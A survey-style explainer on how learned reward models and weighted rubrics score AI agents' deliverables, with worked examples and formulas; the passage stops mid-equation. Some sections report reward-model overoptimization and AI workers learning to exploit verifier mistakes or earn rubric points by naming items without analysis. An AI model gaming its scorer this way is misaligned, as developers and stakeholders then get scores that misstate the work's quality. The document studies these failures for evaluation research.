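# Learned utility estimators and rubrics as scorers of AI agents' work

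## What is compared when a learned utility estimator and a rubric score the same work?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as web search, a spreadsheet program or a code editor to do a job and deliver a finished product. Learned utility estimators and rubrics both score that product. A learned utility estimator is a model fitted to records of what people preferred, and it returns one number for the whole product. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria; a person or a program checks them one at a time and combines the results. Developers use both kinds of score to pick the best of several outputs, train agents, and report how good an agent is.

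Suppose the head of strategy at a boiler manufacturer asks five agents to estimate the Polish market for home heat pumps. Each delivers a spreadsheet with the calculation and a two-page memo for the board. One has a polished memo, but a formula in its spreadsheet counts replacement units twice. Another has sound arithmetic but gives no source for its prices. The other three fall somewhere in between. The head of strategy has time to read only one properly, so a person or an automated scorer has to choose which.

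The head of strategy is the stakeholder, the person whose judgment of the work counts, and the agents are workers. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2025) uses both terms and represents the stakeholder's satisfaction with an output y on a task x as a function U(y | x). This function is the true utility. Nobody can observe it, and the head of strategy could not write it down. Her verdict after a careful reading is only noisy evidence of it. In *GDPval*, a benchmark of real office jobs from 44 occupations, two experts grading the same deliverable agreed about 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Any choice among the five versions therefore relies on a proxy score, a number that stands in for true utility.

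The stakeholder may not have a single utility function for either scorer to approximate. Masters and colleagues assume there is one, which requires that the stakeholder can compare any two outputs and never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on training models from human feedback, thinks these conditions mostly fail in practice. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the material is complex. Splitting the work into criteria doesn't solve this, because the weighted scores are still added into one number.

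Researchers check whether a proxy score has gone wrong by comparing it with a more trustworthy score, which they call the gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels would have cost too much. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Other models, most of them far smaller, were trained on those labels, and their scores were the proxies. Later work uses "gold" more broadly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use it first for human preference itself, which they define as never observed, and then for the 70-billion-parameter model that supplies the labels in their experiments. Masters and colleagues use it for rubrics written by human experts. A rising gold score is therefore evidence of improvement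 only to the extent that its source is trustworthy.

### The two scorers

To build a learned utility estimator for the heat-pump job, someone collects pairs of market studies and records which study in each pair a reader preferred. Training then adjusts a model until it tends to give the preferred study the higher score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. The trained model can score a single version of the study, returning a number such as 1.3 without reasons. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the influences on that number, along with the annotators' culture and the interface they used. An estimator that supplies the signal for training a worker is usually called a reward model.

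For a rubric, someone writes down what a good study must have, for example that the national total equals the sum of the regional figures, that every price has a dated source, and that the memo gives a range and explains what drives it. Each criterion has a weight and needs a verifier that decides whether the work meets it. A few lines of code can add up the regions, but judging whether the memo really explains its range takes a language model or a person. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: its criteria are explicit, organised, separable, and open to independent checking. The head of strategy can therefore see that a version lost its points on sources, and she can object to the weight. However, the work gets no points for a strength that nobody thought to list.

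Both scorers give each version a single number. The comparison tests whether each scorer gives the higher number to the version the stakeholder would have preferred if she had read them all.

### Holistic or split, learned or written

Reward models and rubrics differ in two respects, though people often contrast them as if they differed in only one. A scorer can judge the work as a whole (holistic scoring) or criterion by criterion. Either kind can be learned from data about people's judgments or written directly by a person, and all four combinations exist.

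| | One overall judgment | Separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitted to people's judgments** | A reward model returns one number for the heat-pump study | A model trained on past preferences writes the criteria or sets the weights |
| **Written, with nothing fitted** | A language model follows a written scale running from "failure" to "strong" | An analyst lists the criteria and weights herself |

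The standard example of a learned, holistic score is the reward for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), OpenAI added an extra output to a language model, fitted it to human choices between pairs of answers, and used the resulting number as the reward. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader for office work is also learned and holistic, but it takes two deliverables and returns a preference between them.

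*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of virtual try-on, where a model generates a picture of a person wearing a garment, gives an example of a holistic score that is not fitted to anyone's preferences. A second model is prompted to rate overall quality with a single number between 0 and 1, with 0.8 and above for strong results, 0.5 to 0.8 for mixed ones, and under 0.2 for failures. The largest hand-written lists of criteria come from professional fields. Chen and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations.

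The remaining combination, a learned scorer that splits its judgment into criteria, is the newest and the easiest to misclassify. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to compare answers by them, starting from contrasts between answers that people preferred and answers they rejected. ARCANE also fits here because it trains a model to write rubrics that match a stakeholder's preferences. It uses the phrase "learned utility estimator" for the score of such a rubric, so its results bear on learned rubrics, and it does not test holistic reward models.

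"Written by hand" is a slightly loose label, because a language model may write the rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* also tests rubrics in which a language model writes new criteria for each prompt. The distinction depends on whether anyone fitted the criteria or weights to recorded judgments.

A prompted judge is a language model that a developer asks to score or compare outputs. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, presents it as the alternative to training a reward model. It counts as an unfitted scorer under the same test, because nobody fitted its verdicts to this stakeholder or to market studies, although the underlying model has usually had some general training on human preferences. Whether the judge is holistic depends on the prompt, and some cases are mixed. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, the judge receives the task's rubric but gives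 one overall verdict, without a separate result for each criterion.

What an experiment can show depends on how its scorers differ. A test of a reward model against an expert's rubric changes both the source of the standard and whether the score is split into criteria. If the rubric does better, the reason may be the splitting, the expert's knowledge, or poor preference data. *When Rubrics Fail* isolates the effect of splitting better, because the same judge model produces the overall score and checks the rubric. *CDRRM* compares learned rubrics with learned single-number models, so both sides are learned from preference data, though not the same data. In ARCANE, the baseline without a rubric is a language model ranking outputs by its own preferences. A gain over that baseline is evidence about how rubrics compare with an unfitted judge, and Masters and colleagues leave a comparison with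 trained generative reward models to future work.

### What people do with the score

The simplest use of a scorer is to choose among finished outputs, as in the heat-pump job. In best-of-N selection, the worker produces N outputs for the same task, the scorer rates each, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the worker. Any scorer can be used, including a prompted judge. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues gave a GPT-5 judge the task, the reference files and four submissions, and had it pick the best.

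Best-of-N has a cost that rises in proportion to N and an effect that rises much more slowly. Gao and colleagues measure the effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the distribution of selected outputs from the worker's ordinary outputs. For best-of-N it equals

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

That gives about 0.64 for four outputs, 1.2 for eight, 5.9 for a thousand, and 10 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used in their largest run. Selection is also limited to the outputs the worker produces. If all five heat-pump studies leave out apartment blocks, the best-scoring one does too.

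A developer can also use the score to train the worker. In rejection sampling, the developer keeps the top-scoring outputs and fine-tunes the worker to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the worker attempts many tasks, the scorer rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the worker's parameters to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated worker. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since a scorer that was accurate on the old outputs may be wrong about new ones. *LexReward* (2026), a framework for scoring legal answers, presents selection and training as the two purposes of a reward model.

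The third use is reporting how good a system is to buyers, researchers or regulators, without using the score to change the outputs. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare unlabelled deliverables from models and human professionals, and reported how often the model's work won or tied. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model they tested in 2025, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* reports the same kind of rate on the same benchmark, but uses a language model instead of experts as the judge. In its consistency check, any two of three judge models agreed on 72% to 77% of comparisons, so the choice of judge can change the result.

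What a scorer must get right depends on how its scores are used. Best-of-N selection only needs the scorer to rank the best output first. The size of its lead and the order of the other outputs don't matter. Reinforcement learning usually also uses the size of the gaps between scores, and it needs the scorer to stay accurate on outputs that didn't exist when the scorer was built.

The level of a score matters when it is reported, but a learned utility estimator's scores have no natural level. Lambert points out that the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Before comparing their models' scores, Gao and colleagues had to shift each model's scores so that the untrained worker averaged zero. Rubric scores have a floor and a ceiling, but work that scores 70% on a lenient rubric may be worse than work that scores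 50% on a strict one. A win rate against human work avoids both problems, but it requires human work to compare against.

### Where the two scorers come from

The learned estimator comes from the study of paired comparison. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone argued that qualities with no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting, can still be placed on a scale by asking people to compare two specimens at a time. The more consistently people choose one specimen over the other, the further apart the two are on the scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for turning comparisons into scores in 1952, and machine-learning researchers later used it to train systems on goals they could not program. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents from human comparisons of short video clips in 2017, and InstructGPT applied the method to general-purpose language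 models in 2022.

Chen and colleagues trace rubrics to educational measurement, where an examiner could mark an essay holistically, with one grade for the whole, or analytically, with separate marks for separate qualities. In that field a holistic scale also counts as a rubric, but Chen and colleagues treat it as a forerunner and use the word mainly for lists of criteria. Educational measurement also has a finer unit, the atomic criterion, which a piece of work either meets or doesn't. Benchmark builders adopted lists of criteria to grade open-ended professional answers for which they had no answer key. The large example from 2025 is HealthBench, whose criteria Chen and colleagues class as atomic.

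Rubrics then moved from grading into training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call this a paradigm shift away from opaque single-number rewards. Much of their case is that people can read a rubric, see why an answer scored low, and change what the rubric rewards. These advantages would help the head of strategy defend her choice to a board, even if a reward model picked the better study more often.

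## How does a model learn a utility from preferences?

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, so developers have to modify it to output a number before they can fit it to people's choices.

### From comparisons to a score

For the heat-pump job, the developer would need many briefs for market studies, with at least two studies per brief for an annotator to compare. An annotator who ranks several studies at once produces more pairs for the same amount of reading. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that pairs from one prompt overlap so much that a model overfits if they are scattered through training, so developers usually keep them in one batch.

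Some annotators also record how strongly they prefer an output, for example on a five-point scale. Developers usually keep only which output was preferred. Meta used the strength ratings for Llama 2, training the reward model to give a larger score gap where the preference was stronger, but dropped this for Llama 3 after the benefit had shrunk.

A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability to every token, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The developer replaces this layer. Inside the model, each token of the text has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and everything before it. The new layer takes the hidden state h of the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text, and computes a weighted sum:

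r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and r is the score. The Bradley–Terry model then converts two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

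Suppose the model gives study A a score of 2.1 and study B a score of 1.1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the annotator prefers A. If she does, the loss is 0.31. If she prefers B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the study she rejected, which is 0.27 if she chose A and 0.73 if she chose B. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore hardly change the weights.

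Each training update usually changes the whole network as well as the new layer, so it also changes the scores of studies that nobody compared. This allows the model to score new work, but it also leads the model to pick up surface features, such as length, that happened to go with preferred outputs. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. To score a new study, they run the brief and the study through the model and read off the score, r.

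*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Developers therefore test a reward model on pairs held back from training and by the results of using its scores. The Bradley–Terry formula is optional. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, and that an ordinary classifier trained on the comparisons can do this too. The right order is enough for best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning usually also relies on the size of the gaps between scores.

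### When the output is files or a long record

The heat-pump study is a spreadsheet and a memo, so the developer has to decide what the scorer reads. This problem arises in 88% of the tasks in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional work. Extracting a file's text loses charts and formatting. Page images keep those but hide the formulas in cells, and can cut off wide sheets. In the study that counts replacement units twice, an image would show the wrong total but not the formula that produced it. *MKA* therefore uses an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as its grader, which can look at rendered pages and run code on the files.

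That grader works from a rubric that states the expected values, so it doesn't need the worker's source files. A holistic scorer has no such rubric, so it can check a figure only against its source material. The GPT-5 judge that Patwardhan and colleagues used had that material in the reference files. A reward model that outputs a single number also makes only one pass over a fixed input, so it cannot open a file to look for what the conversion left out.

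Sometimes the developer wants the scorer to judge how the agent worked as well as what it delivered. A fluent final answer may contradict what a tool returned, and only the record of the agent's steps shows this. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for scorers of agents' work, gave every scorer the tool descriptions, the conversation with the user, and the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and tool responses. Accuracy was fairly stable on records under 4,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 several scorers did worse than chance. Accuracy fell faster with length for judges that read two records side by side than for models that scored one at a time, probably because two records double the input.

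*PRInTS* (2025), a scorer for agents that search for information, handles long histories by keeping a running summary. It rates each candidate next step against the summary and the latest tool response. However, a detail missing from the summary can no longer affect the score.

### What comparisons leave open

The constant b in the new layer cancels out of every score difference, so the scores have no natural zero. A constant that differs from task to task also cancels, because annotators only compare outputs for the same task, such as two heat-pump studies or two contract summaries. Adding 5 to every heat-pump score and nothing to the contract scores would leave all predicted choices unchanged. A heat-pump study that scores 2.1 may therefore be worse by the stakeholder's standards than a contract summary that scores 0.4.

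For the same reason, a score alone can't tell you whether a study is good enough. If all five heat-pump studies are unusable, one still comes first, and its lead can be as large as that of an excellent study over a good one. A stakeholder who needs a threshold has to use other information, such as the score of an earlier study she accepted for the same brief.

Some scorers avoid the problem because they are trained on outcomes. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train on single outputs labelled correct or incorrect. The score estimates the probability that an output is correct, so 0.9 is meaningful without comparison to other scores, at least if the model is well calibrated. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer for coding agents this way, with test results as the labels, but a market study has no equivalent test.

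Within one task, the gap between two scores measures how reliably people prefer one piece of work to the other, not how much the choice matters. If 99 readers in 100 prefer a memo without a typo to the same memo with one, the formula puts the two memos' scores 4.6 apart. If only two readers in three prefer a study with sound arithmetic to one that counts units twice, the gap is 0.7, although the double counting could cost the company far more than the typo.

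### When annotators want different things

The Bradley–Terry formula treats annotators as one person who sometimes makes mistakes. In practice, they may disagree because of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions she was following, and facts she knew that the model did not receive.

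Suppose 60% of readers prefer study A to study B by 0.1 on a common scale of utility, 40% prefer B by 1.0, and every reader always picks the study she prefers. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The example assumes that each reader always picks the option she prefers. If each reader instead chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on her own utilities, those with a slight preference would choose almost at random. B would then win 58% of the comparisons, and the fitted order would agree with average utility. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how much people care, which is lost when careful annotators choose consistently.

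A theoretical result supports this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the output that the fitted model ranks first. In the worst case, this ratio grows at least in proportion to a parameter that measures how consistently annotators choose. Some growth is unavoidable for any method that gets one comparison from each annotator.

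Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and a free choice of score for each output, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks three or more outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. An output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another output drawn from the set. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is minimized, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so ordering outputs by score also orders them by actual average win rate.

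A Borda count depends on which other outputs are in the set. Say 60% of readers prefer A to B, as before, and the developer adds C, a clumsier rewording of B. The 60% rank the outputs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A now wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it moves into first place even though no reader has changed her mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models are prone to this problem because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed correction gives less weight to outputs that closely resemble others in the set.

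A real reward model only approximates the Borda order, since one set of weights has to score everything. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model which computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one output below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Developers also change the rule when they reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to the majority's choice before fitting, which removes the votes of the 40% who prefer B from the data.

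Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, the fitted order still matches average utility. It may not match when disagreement is concentrated on particular outputs. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on users' choices removes information that a minority badly needs.

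Average utility is not obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, whereas a Borda count favours outputs that most people find acceptable. The head of strategy may not want either average. If 60% of her annotators are executives who like a short memo and 40% are analysts who check formulas, the scorer learns a compromise between the two groups, even though she may belong to neither.

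### Learning a distribution of scores

No method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, tries to detect where hidden context matters. The model returns a range of possible scores for each output. In one version it returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

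Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over a fixed grid of scores. A wide spread marks an output whose reception depends on something the model cannot see.

They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models did not receive the criterion, but the method detected that it was hidden. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the visible text explained a 0.53 share of the variation on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

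The researchers then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The distributional models did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, until the researchers ranked responses by the first percentile of each distribution, a pessimistic score that penalises contested responses. The rates then fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the ordinary model's. The experiment used fixed pairs and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

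*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) generalizes the Bradley–Terry model by treating scores as distributions. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains judges to predict what share of annotators would prefer each output. This needs many labels per pair, because if the true share is 60%, an estimate from ten annotators has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Even a perfect estimate of the 60/40 split would not show whether the 40% care ten times as much as the 60%.

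Recording which annotator made each choice would help more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no estimator from the standard class that minimises a loss over the data can reliably recover how much a preference varies between people. But Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the different types of annotator. Few public datasets allow this. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, could not use two datasets. In one, no two people rated the same item, and the other had merged its annotators' ratings and removed their identities. The Anthropic data come from about 115 annotators, according to *MixDPO* (2026), and do not record who labelled which pair.

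### Models that write a critique first

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgment as text. It usually reads the task and two outputs, writes a critique of each, then chooses A or B. *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes such models from prompted judges, which are not trained to judge. The terms are not settled, and Lambert covers both kinds under one heading.

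Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, and each critique gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the human annotator's choice and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded critiques more likely. Writing out the reasoning doesn't remove hidden context. If annotators split 60/40 on a pair, the model gets the highest average reward by always choosing the response that the majority prefers.

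Some generative models also return numbers. NVIDIA's model for training *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) generates an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then a helpfulness score for each and a score for their ranking. Generating the extra text takes computing time, and comparing answers in pairs multiplies that time. For the later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA compared every pair of a worker's attempts at a prompt. Sixteen attempts would require 120 critiques, whereas a model that returns a single number needs 16 short passes. Models that compare pairs may also favour whichever output comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders.

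A critique is useful to the head of strategy only if it is sound. A model can write a flawed critique and still reach the right verdict, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with those of human annotators in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Gemini 2.5 Pro paired a correct choice with a flawed critique in 26% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a small open model trained as a judge in 44%. These figures are approximate because a language model did the comparison. The team then gave extra reward during training for critiques that made the same main points as a human's, and this improved the verdicts too.

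### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Anyone can download reward models of both kinds. Lambert writes in his book that generative models tend to trail those that output a single number on reward-model benchmarks, but results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly on three benchmarks. RewardBench is the oldest and most widely used. RM-Bench tests whether models can detect subtle errors and avoid bias towards style. Plan-RewardBench is Wang, Hu and colleagues' benchmark of agents' records.

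| Model | Output | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Plan-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Single number | 95.1 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Single number | 93.7 | 82.6 | 66.5 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | Reasoning, then verdict | 92.1 | 85.9 | – |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning, then verdict | – | – | 66.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | Prompted judge | – | – | 70.0 |

*Think Twice* (2025), which introduced BR-RM, concluded from the first two columns that single-number models do better on the older test and reasoning models on the harder one. The Skywork figures, from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), weaken that conclusion. The Skywork model has 8 billion parameters and outputs a single number, yet on RM-Bench it comes within about three points of BR-RM and beats a single-number model almost nine times its size. Training data and base model seem to matter at least as much as the form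 of the output.

No kind of scorer is strong on agents' records. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested about 20 scorers, and the best, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70% of the time. It is a general model with no special training as a judge. The leading general models in that test dated from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Newer designs also try to give the scorer more information. *OpenReward* (2025), for example, trains a generative model to call tools and gather evidence before it judges a long output.

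*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy predicts well how a reward model will do in best-of-N selection, but that high accuracy is not enough to make a model good for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives an example from creative writing, comparing judges trained to reason before choosing with judges trained to give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size tested. But when the judges' choices were used to train a second model to write stories, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings.

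The gold score in that experiment came from a larger verdict-only model, which may favour judges of its own kind. That model agreed with readers' votes on 79% of human-written story pairs, but nobody checked it against people on the stories that the trained writers produced. The two groups of judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results.

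## How does a rubric produce a score?

A rubric's score depends on choices about its criteria, weights, verifiers and formula, and each of these choices can change which output comes first.

### Writing the criteria and setting the weights

HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's medical benchmark, is the standard example of an expert-written rubric set, with about ten yes/no criteria for each conversation. Physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), and the benchmark covers seven themes and five aspects of quality. HealthBench also has consensus criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient. One is that the answer states an emergency referral clearly, without burying it in other text.

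The heat-pump study is more like the tasks in *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents. Each of its 101 tasks asks for a long report and has 20 to 43 criteria. One person drafted each task and its rubric, a second commented until both were satisfied, and a third did a final independent review. The writers and reviewers were skilled at designing tasks and worked only on subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in every field. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 per task.

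That cost is the main reason developers have language models write rubrics, sometimes after inspecting the material behind a task, such as a code repository. The wording of the criteria also affects how closely model and human graders agree. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to their criteria, agreement rose by one to three points on a 100-point scale, but it fell by about 20 points when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria.

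The people who write the criteria usually set the weights too. Sharma and colleagues used a scale from −5 to +5, on which 4 and 5 mark mandatory criteria and negative weights mark faults. An analyst can also infer weights from old marks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, using chemistry exams that had a yes/no result for every criterion and a total mark from a teaching assistant, but no weights. They found the weights that best reproduced the totals, and for three of the four questions those weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

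### Checking each criterion

Suppose an analyst at the boiler manufacturer writes three criteria for the heat-pump study: the required files are present (weight 0.2), the calculations are correct (0.5), and the memo is clear (0.3). A short program can check the first by listing the files. Another can check the second by recomputing ten key totals and returning the share that match. Code gives the same result every time, but it only checks what the programmer specified. A program that only redoes the sums will pass a spreadsheet that adds up correctly but uses the wrong number of households.

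A person or a model has to judge a criterion such as clarity. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to get a verdict from a language model. The model can write out "yes" or "no". A developer can also read the probabilities the model gives to those two words and use the difference between their logarithms as a graded score. The third way is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state and returns a probability that the output meets the criterion. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model on science questions, the probe matched GPT-4o's verdicts far better than the other two methods did.

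Developers can also buy models built only to classify. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two that read a whole rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation. Ordinary language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons with either classifier. The savings matter most in training, where a verifier may have to check dozens of criteria on thousands of outputs. During training, a worker can also learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

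### Adding the results

Let v_i be the result for criterion i, from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met), and w_i its weight. The usual score is

S = (sum of w_i · v_i over all criteria) / (sum of w_i over criteria with positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so v_i = 1 means that the output has the fault and loses points. Negative weights don't enter the denominator, so an output that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores exactly 1. *RAR^2* (2026) explains that dividing makes scores comparable between tasks whose rubrics differ in length or total weight. Many implementations also raise negative scores to 0, so all outputs that would have scored below 0 tie.

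Two of the agents' studies, A and B, get these results:

| Criterion | Weight | A's result | B's result | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required files present | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Calculations correct | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Memo clear | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.75 | 0.77 |

B scores 0.02 higher than A, although four of B's ten totals are wrong. B gains 0.12 over A for its clearer memo and loses 0.10 for its worse arithmetic. The files criterion has a fifth of the weight but doesn't affect the order, because both studies meet it. A would win if calculations had more than twice the weight of clarity. Moving 0.04 from clarity to calculations would therefore reverse the result, and few people could say with confidence whether clarity should have a weight of 0.30 or 0.26.

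### Yes/no or graded, together or one at a time

Yes/no verdicts are simpler to check, but they lose information, and whether A or B ranks higher then depends on the pass mark. If the analyst counted a criterion as met at 0.7 or above, A would score 0.7 and B 0.5. With a pass mark of 0.85, A would score 0.2 and B would still score 0.5.

Sharma and colleagues recommend yes/no verdicts because model graders agreed with people much better on them than on a three-way scale that allowed partial credit. Agreement (F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes/no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for three-way verdicts, but the figures are not directly comparable because the first averages over two categories and the second over three. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specifications written by agents, adding a third category made little difference to agreement between model judgments. Two judgments agreed 94%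 of the time on whether a criterion was satisfied, and 92% when the judges also had to separate contradicted criteria from merely unsatisfied ones. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, among numerical scales, people and models agreed best on one from 0 to 5. A short graded scale therefore seems usable for qualities like clarity, where a yes/no answer would hide most of the differences.

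The developer must also decide whether the verifier judges one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. Separate calls are meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a well-written memo raises the verdict on its arithmetic. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with three language models on about 5,000 verdicts from nine sets of human-judged work. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy in 23 of 27 comparisons. Judging the whole rubric at once was about six points more accurate for two models on learners' essays, and about five points less accurate in two other cases. Separate calls needed almost five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with two of the models, because most of the expense was generating text for each criterion, which both methods required.

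Although the methods are similarly accurate, switching between them changed 12% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the model. Much of that was ordinary inconsistency, since repeating the same whole-rubric request changed 7% to 14%. When two outputs' scores are only 0.02 apart, as A's and B's are, one changed verdict can decide which ranks higher.

### Gates and penalties

In a weighted sum, strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. Even Sharma and colleagues' mandatory criteria go into the same sum, so a report can miss one and recover the points elsewhere. A gate prevents this by requiring an output to pass certain criteria before the others count. If the head of strategy requires at least 0.7 for calculations, B scores 0 and A keeps its 0.75.

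Gates differ in how much of the score they affect. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole score to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. In *RUBAS* (2026), a framework for training agents to act safely, an agent that breaks a strict rule gets a penalty score for the group of criteria containing that rule, but the other groups still count.

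*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts a medical rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Before training anything, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the score changed. When the criteria's points were simply added up, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria without rewording them removed the gain from naming an item. The researchers then rewrote each group as one description and added a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. Recommending a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, though it had not lowered it before. Deleting the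 key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points, so the new rubric's penalty for the worst omission remained too small.

A hard gate makes one verdict decisive, so a verifier's mistake there can wipe out a good study's score. It also ties all the outputs that fail, which is no help if all five studies do. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer rule. Where one criterion is a prerequisite for another, they multiply the second result by

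p + (1 − p) · λ

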